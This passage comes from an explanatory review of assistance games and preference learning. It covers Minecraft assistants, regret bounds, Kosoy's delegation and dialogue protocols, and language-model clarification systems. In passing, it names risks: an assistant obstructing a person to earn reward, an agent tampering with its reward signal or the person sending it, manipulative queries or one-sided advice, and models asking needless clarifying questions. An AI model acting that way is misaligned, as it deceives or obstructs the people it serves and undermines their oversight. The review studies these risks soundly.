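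Ten people then took the principal's place in a version where the assistant saw only images. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, and their average score was 4.2 with it and 3.8 without, a statistically significant difference. The assistant misunderstood which object to collect in 12 per cent of games. In the other assisted games, the average score was 4.7, about the same as for two trained programs. The assistants could work with people without difficulty, but sometimes misread them because they had adapted to the behaviour of a particular program. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with many partners.

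These games had only two possible goals. *Human-AI Collaboration* called assistance games "extremely intractable to solve" on a larger scale, because it is hard for deep reinforcement learning to work out someone's preferences and coordinate with them at the same time. It recommended studying the two problems separately. Laidlaw and colleagues largely overcame this difficulty in Minecraft, but their experiments also show that it was real.

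Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A new assistant that does not know what the person is building mostly puts blocks in the wrong places, so with PPO it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several improvements, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it contributed only about 7 per cent of the house. They note that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

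Their own system, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action but does both while the person builds, updating its plans as its predictions change. The assistant could build 27 per cent of the house this way. Digging the foundation requires little knowledge of the design, much like making Alice's pie crust, while the final decorations require a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained using methods similar to those commonly used for language models. One predicted what the builder would do next, and another also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The simulated builder in this comparison combined planning with imitation of real players and worked about as fast as they did.

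| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. This is strong evidence that learning while acting can work with complicated goals, though every mistake in Minecraft is easy to reverse. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, both players also learn while they act, and there is a proven limit on how much reward they lose.

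Woodward's assistants and AssistanceZero still learned a great deal before they worked with people. They practised on simulated partners, where wrong moves harmed nobody, and learned how a person's actions reveal a goal. They could then learn the particular goal during the game. A household robot could similarly learn in advance how people express their wishes and which actions are dangerous, then ask Alice about the filling when she gets home.

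## What can be proved about an AI that asks before it acts?

Anyone who lets a robot learn on the job will want to know how many mistakes to expect. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), prove an upper limit. Their robot performs a long series of tasks for the same person, and the reward in each task is

Y = θ + R

The robot knows R, the goal of the particular task, such as parking the car. It has to learn θ, which covers what the person cares about in every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours' cars. In each task the robot proposes a policy. If the policy's value is within ε of the best possible, the person is satisfied. Otherwise the robot has surprised them, and they show it the best behaviour.

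### A limit on surprises

Suppose θ consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, one for each state or feature. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, that contains every θ it still considers possible, and acts as if the one at the centre were true. When it surprises the person, their demonstration reveals on which side of the centre the true θ lies. The robot discards the other half and fits the smallest ellipsoid around the rest. Each surprise therefore shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, about 12 per cent when d = 3. The cuts never remove a θ within ε/2 of the true one, so the shrinking has to stop, and the number of surprises is at most

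2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

| Numbers to learn (d) | Most surprises at ε = 0.1 | Most surprises at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101 | 156 |
| 10 | 1,064 | 1,571 |

The limit holds over any number of tasks, even if an opponent picks them to confuse the robot. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the limit by only about half. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some series of tasks causes a number of surprises that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), so a better algorithm might lower the limit, but not below that rate of growth.

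A robot that can set the tasks itself does much better. In every state, it lets the person either stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and it adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice shows whether the state's hidden reward plus that bonus or penalty is above or below 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

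When someone else sets the tasks, the robot may never learn θ. For example, a robot that believes the person likes pressing the left button can serve coffee from the original drinks machine for years without the person objecting. If someone then swaps the buttons, the robot will serve tea, the person will object, and the robot will learn from the objection. The theorem limits how many times this can happen, but it doesn't limit how long the robot can go before a mistake is revealed.

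The proof assumes that θ never changes, that the robot knows how each task works, that the person's demonstrations are optimal, and that the person notices every policy that falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues suggest that a shortfall the person does not notice should not count as a mistake. That is reasonable when the shortfall is minor, such as a slightly crooked parking job, but a person can also fail to notice a serious one, such as lead in the water used to make coffee.

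The count also doesn't measure how bad each surprise is. If the person inspects the policy before the robot carries it out, a dreadful plan harms nobody, but few people could check a policy that covers every possible state. In a more realistic version, the person watches the robot act and objects to a clearly bad action, but only after the robot has taken it. The person then demonstrates from the state where it happened, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach the problem. The number of surprises is still limited, but the limit now also grows with 1/ε², because one demonstration is a noisy sample and the robot has to collect a batch before each cut.

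### Four ways to convey values

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy studies the case in which even one surprise is unacceptable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes her programme's aim as a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, with which someone could prove that a particular design does what its users want. When she first set out the programme in 2018, she listed four ways for an agent to learn a person's values.

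| Mechanism | What the agent receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal communication | A full reward function, a reward signal given by hand, or ratings of hypothetical situations | Values are too complicated to write down exactly |
| Informal communication | Ordinary language, or another medium whose meaning it must learn | The agent has to work out what the words mean |
| Demonstration | The sight of a person pursuing their values | People cannot demonstrate wishes they are unable to fulfil |
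| Reverse engineering | A complete description of the person, such as an uploaded brain | Probably unrealistic, though useful in thought experiments |

A reward signal is easier to provide than a complete reward function, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper with the signal or with the person who sends it. The signal also gives little information about a distant goal until the agent reaches that goal. Kosoy therefore expected that a good protocol might combine several mechanisms, and that formal communication alone would suit tasks of limited scope.

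### Letting an advisor decide

Suppose a robot finds two unmarked bottles under the sink. One descales the drinks machine and the other destroys it, and the machine will soon break down if nobody descales it. The robot doesn't know which bottle is which, so it has an even chance of losing every future cup of coffee. If it does, its regret grows in proportion to time, and later learning can't help. Kosoy calls a state the robot can't recover from a *trap*. Because of traps, no algorithm can guarantee slowly growing regret in every environment, even if only two environments are possible.

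Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that can hand any decision to an advisor, whose action then takes effect as if the agent had chosen it. The agent knows neither the reward function nor how the world works, and the advisor knows both, so this is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The agent needs to ask only when the best action differs between its hypotheses, and the advisor's choice is then evidence about which hypothesis is true.

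Kosoy proves that a Bayesian agent in this position achieves nearly all of the possible value as its planning horizon grows, provided that its list of hypotheses contains the truth. The advisor can make mistakes, but they have to be more rational than a certain minimum, β, which rises with the horizon t. A commenter on the proof explains the rate. The agent asks whenever it expects acting alone to lose more than about

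1 / (β × t^(1/3))

The AI acts alone on most of the t steps, so its losses on those steps add up to at most about t^(2/3)/β. It asks the advisor at most about t^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time because the advisor is imperfect, which adds at most about t^(2/3)/β more. Both totals approach zero as t grows if β grows faster than t^(2/3). For example, if β equals t, each total is at most about t^(-1/3), ignoring constant factors.

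| Planning horizon (steps) | Most requests for advice | Share of steps | Loss from each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |

Over a longer horizon, the agent asks more often in total, but on a smaller share of the steps. An advisor may still pick up the wrong bottle by accident. The theorem holds despite such mistakes only because the expected loss from each piece of advice has to shrink as more of the future depends on it.

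*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves an explicit regret bound for the idea when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. Other researchers had used human help to avoid traps, but Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that avoids traps this way.

These theorems cover irreversible harm, which the limit on surprises does not, but they assume a very capable advisor. In the first proof, the best action must always be the one the advisor is most likely to take, so the agent learns little about tasks that people do badly. The advisor must also be available at every step. A designer could group many steps into one decision so that the agent consults the advisor less often, but the obvious way of doing this makes the regret bound exponentially worse.

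The first proof relaxes one assumption by letting the advisor have only beliefs about the environment. The agent then learns to do as well as anyone could with those beliefs, as long as it correctly regards them as well calibrated. An advisor who is sure that the wrong bottle is the descaler will pass that error on. Kosoy considers this guarantee about the best one can expect, since somebody has to know about a trap beforehand for the agent to avoid it.

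The proof also allows for *corruption*, in which someone manipulates or replaces the advisor, or tampers with the messages between advisor and agent. It requires that the agent can avoid corruption for a long time without losing much value, and that the advisor is as averse to corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy describes the second requirement as much too strong, since an agent that had already learned a good deal could often act sensibly without the advisor.

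### Learning by giving advice

People can take good advice even when they lack the skill to demonstrate what they want. For example, someone who would lose to Kasparov cannot show by playing him that they want to win money at chess. Kosoy's protocol *learning by teaching* uses people's ability to take advice. It involves two people, an advisor who talks and an operator who acts, and an AI that can choose among three modes.

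| Mode | Who gives advice | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| I | Advisor | Operator |
| II | AI | Operator |
| III | Nobody | AI |

In Kosoy's example, the operator receives two networks and has to match their points so that the connections agree. If the operator usually fails, an AI that only watches may never work out what the task is. In mode II, it can guess the task, solve the puzzle on that assumption and offer the solution. An operator who could not have found the answer can still recognise it, and the AI learns from their acceptance that it guessed right. It can then do the task itself in mode III.

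The protocol combines demonstration with informal communication, because the AI has to learn what the advisor's words mean. It also adds a new danger, that the AI's advice can mislead the operator or do them lasting harm. The AI is supposed to learn from the advisor which advice is safe, much as it does when delegating. Kosoy later judged this protection insufficient, because an AI that gives only advice a human might have given could still present every argument for a plan and none against it.

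In Kosoy's proposed repair, the AI instead assumes that the operator is nearly optimal after hearing a debate in which at least one of two sides gives the best advice. The debate need not take place, because an AI that believes it would lead to a good outcome will skip it only for something better. This is a sensible assumption to explore, but she offered it as a research direction and gave no regret bound for the protocol.

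### Questions that can go wrong

Her next proposal, *dialogic reinforcement learning*, lets the AI ask the person questions directly, in a formal language that can refer to the environment, the person's values and the ways in which someone might manipulate them. Most people wouldn't understand such questions, so the AI attaches an *annotation*, an explanation in ordinary words. The person can reject the annotation as unclear, or accept it and answer. Once both sides understand a concept, later questions can use it to define harder ones. The AI is judged against what somebody with all the person's knowledge could have achieved.

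Kosoy reduces this to a small game for mathematicians to study. The AI has a set of actions, each with an unknown reward between 0 and 1, and a set of *queries*, each of which it can combine with any annotation. It knows what each query means, but not which of several hypotheses matches the person's beliefs. In each round it either takes an action, which earns the reward and ends the game, or puts a query to the person, with one of three results:

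- The person can answer, and the AI receives a number, such as the reward they expect from an action.
- The person cannot answer, and the AI learns nothing.
- The query ends the game with a reward of zero, for example because it manipulated the person.

In a simple example, an AI must serve a person either coffee or tea, and the person is equally likely to want either one. The right drink earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so serving a drink without asking earns 0.5 on average. Asking first reveals which drink the person wants, but with probability p it ends the game with no reward. Asking therefore earns 1 − p on average, which is more than 0.5 when p is below 0.5.

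That threshold seems reckless, and it follows from treating the wrong drink as no better than manipulating the person. If the wrong drink is worth 0.99 instead, acting at once earns 0.995 on average. An answer can then add at most 0.005, so the AI should ask only when p is below 0.005.

The choice of annotation also matters. In this example, the probabilities are invented, the wrong drink is again worth 0, and the AI guesses if it gets no answer.

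| What the AI does | Person answers | Person can't answer | Game ends | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | – | – | – | 0.50 |
| Asks formally, with no explanation | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Asks with a plain explanation | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Asks with a persuasive explanation | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the AI can ask twice, and a failed question has no effect on the next, it does best to use the plain explanation both times, which earns 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.875 = 0.93. With no limit on questions, it could repeat the harmless formal version until the person happened to answer, and then always serve the right drink. That would take ten questions on average, so Kosoy asks for algorithms that earn nearly the best reward with few questions.

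A real AI won't know the probability that a question does harm. As a defence, Kosoy suggests *quantilisation*, in which the AI picks at random from the best-scoring share of an ordinary set of questions instead of searching for the single best one. If one ordinary question in a million is harmful, a random choice from the top 1 per cent is harmful at most one time in 10,000. This relies on useful questions being much easier to find than malicious ones, which is plausible but unproved.

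### Would the advisor stay sensible?

All of these protocols depend on a person's judgement being reliable. Jessica Taylor, who had defended CIRL in the exchange with Armstrong, doubted that it would stay reliable once an AI was involved. For example, someone who cooks safely alone may have no idea what to do if a robot hands them a pan halfway through an unfamiliar recipe. Even if the robot has done only things they might have done themselves, they can't see why it did them.

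Kosoy accepted that this was a problem and proposed that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. Because the AI learns to act as the advisor would at their best, it would keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it before taking over.

Taylor replied that the AI also changes the world in ways the advisor does not understand. If it is carrying out a plan for a nuclear reactor, an advisor who knows nothing about reactors can't tell which next step is safe. She thought that putting the plan in the diary first amounts to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed that the result is much the same, but argued that nobody would have to add transparency separately, because an advisor would not build a reactor without seeing an explanation of how it works, and so an AI that had learned from the advisor wouldn't either.

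The diary helps with missing information, but the person still has to understand what they read and detect falsehoods. Kosoy also suggested assuming that writing in the diary has no side effects, which is hard to reconcile with her own concern that words can manipulate people. The idea is not yet part of any theorem, and she said it deserved a formal analysis with the advisor as a second learning agent.

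### What is still open

Kosoy has proved results about delegation, while learning by teaching and the full dialogic protocol are designs. She posed the small query game as a problem for others, inviting them to prove either that good algorithms exist or that none can exist.

Several obstacles affect all of these protocols. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that approximating the best policy is NP-hard when an environment may contain traps, even with a few simple hypotheses, so there is probably no efficient general method. The theorems on delegation also require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, but the real world contains people and machines too complicated for any agent to model exactly. Theorists understand learning without this assumption fairly well for simple prediction, but much less well for agents that act.

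If the true hypothesis is missing, a regret bound promises nothing. Kosoy pointed out that an AI could then be capable enough to do enormous damage without being able to tell that it should not. She therefore proposed a second condition, which compares running the AI with leaving it on some safe default. For any event S that the AI can observe,

dangerousness = V(default until S, then the best policy) − V(AI until S, then the best policy)

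where the best policy is best according to the person's beliefs. In the example of Alice's pie, let S be her return home. A robot that does nothing until then and makes the whole pie afterwards earns 0.60. One that makes the crust first earns 0.80, so its dangerousness is −0.20. A robot that has used up all the flour on bread can earn nothing, and its dangerousness is 0.60. Kosoy wants this number to stay low for every S, even when the AI's model of the person is wrong.

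She gave an argument that this is possible, since an AI can check whether it correctly predicts a person's answers and fall back on the default when it doesn't. She also gave an argument that it isn't possible if safety depends on debate, because the AI would have to be certain that no further objection could change the person's mind, and no number of past answers can establish that.

Kosoy has since turned to a different protocol, Physicalist Superimitation. She describes it as hypothesised and hopes it will reliably learn a user's values and act on them.

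### Learning a code over many rounds

The strongest recent guarantees come from a setting without traps. In the repeated assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, each round starts afresh, so serving the wrong drink in one round does not affect the next. The assistant sees the person's action, such as taking a blue cup, and has to learn what it means from the rewards that follow, without asking questions.

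They measure success by *assistance regret*. A policy π_H for the person gives an action for each preference θ, and a policy π_A for the assistant gives a response to each of the person's actions. Over T rounds the regret is

α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ r(what the two players did; θ_t)

The maximum is taken over all fixed pairs of policies, with the best pair chosen in hindsight. Setting α to 1 − 1/e gives the benchmark that the algorithms approach, which is about 63 per cent of that maximum. Suppose half of the mornings call for coffee and half for tea, and a blue or white cup could signal which. The best pair earns 1 per round, so the long-run guarantee is 0.63. An assistant that ignores the cups and always makes coffee earns 0.50, so the guarantee adds little here. With ten equally common drinks and ten cups, the guarantee would still be 0.63, but always making the same drink would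 earn only 0.10.

Finding a good pair of policies is hard because there are so many. Ten preferences, ten actions for the person and ten for the assistant give 10²⁰ pairs. The proof simplifies the search by treating the assistant's policy as a list of entries such as "blue cup, coffee", from which the person picks whichever suits them that morning. A new entry adds less value when the list is already long, and known methods for such problems find a list with at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best list's value.

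The two players must then learn to use the same list without discussing it. In the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person changes plan only rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly by running a separate learning program for each action the person might take. Apart from a small allowance for bad luck, the total regret is at most the regret of an ideal joint planner plus what the assistant loses while catching up after each change. If the players agree in advance how to signal a new plan through a series of actions, the assistant catches up faster, and total regret grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4).

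The guarantee is still too weak to be useful in a kitchen. Even if each side has only two actions and the constant hidden by the mathematical notation is 1, the bound takes more than a trillion rounds to come within 0.1 per round of the 0.63 benchmark. With the agreed code, it takes about 240 million. These are upper limits, and the algorithms probably learn much faster in practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic.

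The guarantee allows preferences to change between rounds only on a schedule fixed before the game begins. It no longer applies if serving Alice cherry pie makes her want more cherry pie. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. It also leaves open the case of a long interaction with one fixed preference, such as when a robot must take many steps to make dinner before it finds out whether Alice likes it.

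## How well do language models question people about what they want?

Kosoy's dialogic protocol requires an AI that can put a formal question into words a person understands. Language models do this easily, and they can also interpret the reply. This means people can answer in their own words instead of picking one of two paths, and designers don't have to list every feature in advance. MAPLE's route planner already accepted remarks in ordinary language, but could use them only to set weights on its ten concepts. A kitchen robot that writes its own questions can ask whether the coffee grinder is too loud before seven, even if nobody listed noise as a feature.

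The best-known early system of this kind is GATE, which Belinda Li and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, first circulated in 2023. A language model asks the person open-ended questions, then uses the transcript to make its decisions. GATE stores only the transcript, without a reward function or probabilities, so the model has to infer the person's preferences again for every decision.

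### From a conversation to a list of rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns an interview into a short list of written rules. In the paper's example, someone asks for a drink to go with a sandwich. Iced green tea, water and coffee all satisfy the request, so the choice depends on what this person likes.

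CLIPR starts with about ten sample requests and the possible actions for each, without the right answers. A language model looks for attributes, such as temperature or sweetness, that differ between the options in at least one sample and that the conversation hasn't settled yet, then asks about one of them. When a participant in the user study said they wanted their drinks "Cold, always", the agent moved on to caffeine and sweetness. The samples keep the interview on matters that will affect the agent's choices. Calculating the value of information serves the same purpose, but CLIPR chooses its questions without any such calculation.

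At each turn, the model also judges whether it has enough information to write down the person's full preferences. If so, it outputs a marker that ends the interview. Otherwise it asks another question, up to a limit of ten in the simulations and five in the user study. CLIPR thus relies on the model's own judgment about when to stop, whereas Bıyık and colleagues' robot stopped when no question's expected benefit exceeded its penalty.

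The model then writes a numbered list of rules based on the conversation and the samples. The participant who wanted cold drinks had also asked for no caffeine after 2 pm. CLIPR wrote a rule to avoid caffeinated drinks "after lunch", which is not quite the same for someone who eats at noon. But the person can read this rule and correct it, which would be much harder if the model interpreted the transcript directly, without writing down rules.

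Once the agent is at work, the person accepts or corrects each decision. CLIPR processes decisions in batches and considers asking another question when

average accuracy so far − accuracy in the latest batch > 1.5σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the batch accuracies. Suppose four batches score 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The average is 0.75 and σ is 0.15, so the drop of 0.25 exceeds the threshold of 0.225. The model can then ask the person what went wrong and propose new rules, which CLIPR adopts only if they do at least as well on the decisions made since the last change. CLIPR always considers a question after the first batch. However, the average includes the latest batch, so in the second and third batches even a complete failure is too small a drop to exceed the threshold.

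Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household decisions and averaged the results over four language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user and answered questions based on an invented profile.

| Percentage of decisions that matched the profile | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
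| GATE | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| Sample requests with the right answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |

An interview clearly helps, and CLIPR does better than GATE on all three. Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's lead over GATE to the rules. The rules may not explain all of it, because CLIPR also gets feedback on whether its decisions were right and GATE does not. A practical advantage of the rules is that another language model can use them, and many worked about as well after the transfer.

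Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER, a method that learns from continual corrections. On 14 requests similar to the samples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0 per cent of the time and GATE 69.5 per cent, a difference of about two decisions per person. On 41 less familiar requests, the figures were 87.3 and 85.3 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Participants rated CLIPR as taking less effort than the other two, and 29 of 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

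### Calculating which question to ask

GATE and CLIPR let a language model choose which questions to ask. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large evaluation in which 29 per cent of leading models' attempts to find out a user's preferences led to a worse response than a generic one, which is a reason to doubt that models choose questions well. The paper's system, CAPE, returns to keeping an explicit belief about the user's preferences and chooses questions by information gain.

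CAPE personalises answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions. A physical therapist and a patient may both ask about back pain, for example, but want different explanations. CAPE considers 15 criteria for each task, such as formal definitions or humour, and a typical user cares about only two to four of them. Before it is used, CAPE learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It summarises each user by a hidden variable, which might stand for a type of person, and uses Bayes' rule to update the variable's probabilities each time the user answers a question.

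CAPE therefore also learns something from each answer about criteria that haven't come up. Suppose that half of a café's customers are coffee enthusiasts. Ninety per cent of the enthusiasts want to know where the beans come from and 80 per cent want them freshly ground, compared with 20 and 10 per cent of the other customers. If a customer asks where the beans come from, the probability that they are an enthusiast rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and the probability that they want freshly ground beans rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

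Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with an 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, which they either prompted to ask good questions or trained by reinforcement learning. Each method could ask five questions. GPT-4.1 then wrote a response for the profile the method had predicted. The scores below are averages over four subjects, where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full profile scores 100.

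| Method | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama prompted to ask | 5 | 25.3 |
| Llama trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Assuming everyone has average preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

The trained model did worse than a method that asks no questions. It asked nearly fixed lists of questions, and in mathematics it asked every user the same ones regardless of their answers. When two users gave different answers, CAPE asked them different next questions 39 to 62 per cent of the time.

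But CAPE's five questions added only about five points to the score for average preferences. With the same belief model, random questions did almost as well, and choosing them carefully saved about one question per user. Most of CAPE's success therefore comes from the belief model, which was trained on complete profiles of other users to predict how preferences go together. CAPE also loses much of what language models had added, because it can ask only about criteria on its list and users answer with ratings. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and answers to future work.

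### When people have not decided what they want

All of these systems assume that the person already has preferences and only needs to report them, but someone who wants a robot to be "respectful" may never have thought about what that involves. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents an interview that helps people decide what they want and produces a reward function for one person instead of an average over many.

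The main example is a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. The person watches a few varied recordings of one agent picking apples and explains whether it behaved respectfully in each. A language model then suggests features the person may be using, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and others to consider, such as whether it picks up rubbish. The person responds to these suggestions and can explain the recordings again if they have changed their mind.

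The system then asks about the recording it finds hardest to classify, which is the one with the highest

U = 1 − | P(respectful) − P(disrespectful) |

U is 0.90 when the model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.02 when it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The finished reward function is the language model itself, which reads the whole conversation and gives a new behaviour a reward of 1 or 0. Systems such as Eureka also start from a person's description, but they do not help the person reconsider it.

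An earlier version of the work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), reports the orchard study in detail. Together, the 21 participants used 12 features to define respect, and one participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. The conversations took 16 minutes on average.

| Reward model | Balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) |
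|---|---|
| One neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% |
| A separate network for each person, with 30 labels | 59% |
| Language model, explanations given before reflection | 59% |
| Language model, whole reflective conversation | 68% |

The pooled network shows that averaging can work badly for people who disagree. The full conversation produced a significant gain of nine points (p = 0.002), but reflection may account for only part of it, because the conversation also included explanations of the hardest recordings. Blair and colleagues report improvements of 9 to 12 per cent across this study and another, in which nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. An accuracy of 68 per cent is still too low for a robot to rely on, but the language models were old and participants could repeat each stage at most once.

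### Asking now or being corrected later

An assistant that interviews a person before acting can waste their time, as Shah's household robot did when it asked about aliens. It can instead wait until a request is unclear, then decide whether a question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as an assistance game played in conversation. Its system, REVOIR, compares the expected improvement from an answer with the trouble of asking, and takes into account that the person might correct a mistake anyway.

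Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot for a hot drink, and the robot assigns probability 0.60 to coffee and 0.40 to tea. The right drink gives a reward of 1. Answering a question lowers the reward by 0.10, and so does correcting the robot.

| Situation | Expected reward if it makes coffee now | Expected reward if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| The person has to accept the drink | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The person can send it back | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96 | 0.90 |
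| They can send it back, but a wasted drink loses 0.30 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84 | 0.90 |

In the middle case the robot should just make coffee, because a question always takes up the person's time and a correction is needed only 40 per cent of the time.

A request in a real conversation can have too many possible meanings to list, so for questions about facts, REVOIR has a language model propose five interpretations in words and score how well each fits the conversation. It then generates five candidate questions, simulates the user's replies under different interpretations, and estimates how good its response would be after each reply. It asks the best question only if the estimated improvement over responding immediately outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question.

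Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that ask until they have reduced their uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total, counting both questions and corrections. Ordinary prompting led to very few questions and worse answers. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer did not fix this, and above a low reasoning setting it asked hardly any questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it has understood the question.

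The other test was a simulated kitchen in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. With Llama 3.1 70B and some examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a method that always asked, so it must have made better use of the answers.

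REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it has the same weakness as the robot that always served water because neither of two questions was useful on its own. In the kitchen, it also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, so it couldn't make the pie crust while waiting for Alice.

### Too few questions or too many?

By default, many models start work on a task before they know what it is. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) separates understanding a task from carrying it out. The hidden state is the full task and how far the user has got in expressing it. A language model plays the user, who might want a toy excavator for a small child but begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns before it commits. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranks 15 possible tasks, so a random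 guess is right 6.7 per cent of the time.

Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on shopping, professional work and computing tasks, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

| Percentage that ranked the right task first | Shopping | Professional work | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 22.0 | 27.6 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9 | 40.0 | 61.2 |
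| Qwen3.5 35B | 53.9 | 27.4 | 29.3 |

GPT-5.4 typically started work after one or two turns, whatever the subject. But asking more questions is not enough. The small Qwen3.5 9B took six to nine turns and found the right product only 16 per cent of the time. In shopping, all 14 models did about equally well once they knew what to buy, so the differences in their scores must come from how well they found out what the user wanted.

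Fifty people then took the assistant's place and questioned the simulated user about five products, with somewhat clearer opening requests. They identified the right product 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the median model and 37 per cent for the best, GLM-5.1. With so few people and products, the lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be due to chance. In a more convincing follow-up, the models read the transcripts of the people's conversations, and their median score rose to 49.5 per cent. The models could interpret good answers about as well as people could, but their own questions had not produced such answers.

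*Ask, Relax, or Act?*, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), reports the opposite failure. Its tasks include choosing a flat and scheduling a meeting, with one preference or goal left open, or with constraints that may be impossible to satisfy. The model should take an action that is acceptable under every possibility if there is one, and ask if there isn't. The tasks come in pairs that look alike, only one of which requires a question or a change to the constraints.

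GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 per cent of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it could have acted without asking for or changing anything. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on such tasks. These are errors by the standard of value of information too, because a question is worth nothing if one action is right whatever the answer. The test is stricter than value of information in one respect, because it requires a question even if the alternative is very unlikely or hardly matters.

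The instructions made a large difference. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried two more detailed versions. One specified exactly what a response should contain, and the other also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Percentage of pairs with both decisions right | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 85.7 | 74.1 | 84.4 |
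| Exact description of the response | 89.2 | 81.7 | 91.6 |
| The same, plus evidence | 95.2 | 88.7 | 94.0 |

The improvement may come from writing down the best action under each possibility, which is most of what a model needs to do to decide whether a question matters. A developer could add such an instruction today without training anything.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may be too quick to ask when a prompt draws attention to missing information and too slow when it doesn't. Li and colleagues' prompts showed what information was missing and offered a question as one of four responses, whereas Dai and colleagues' assistants had to detect on their own that a request was vague. GPT-6 Astra is also newer than any model Dai and colleagues tested.

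### Training models to ask

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask for clarification while booking restaurants, trains and hotels. They generated 25,000 conversations with deliberate ambiguities. The model received one reward for marking its reasoning and its question correctly, and another from a language model that judged whether the question was relevant, clear and specific. Although it received no reward for finishing the booking, its success rate on a standard set of booking tasks rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1 per cent, and the conversations did not get longer.

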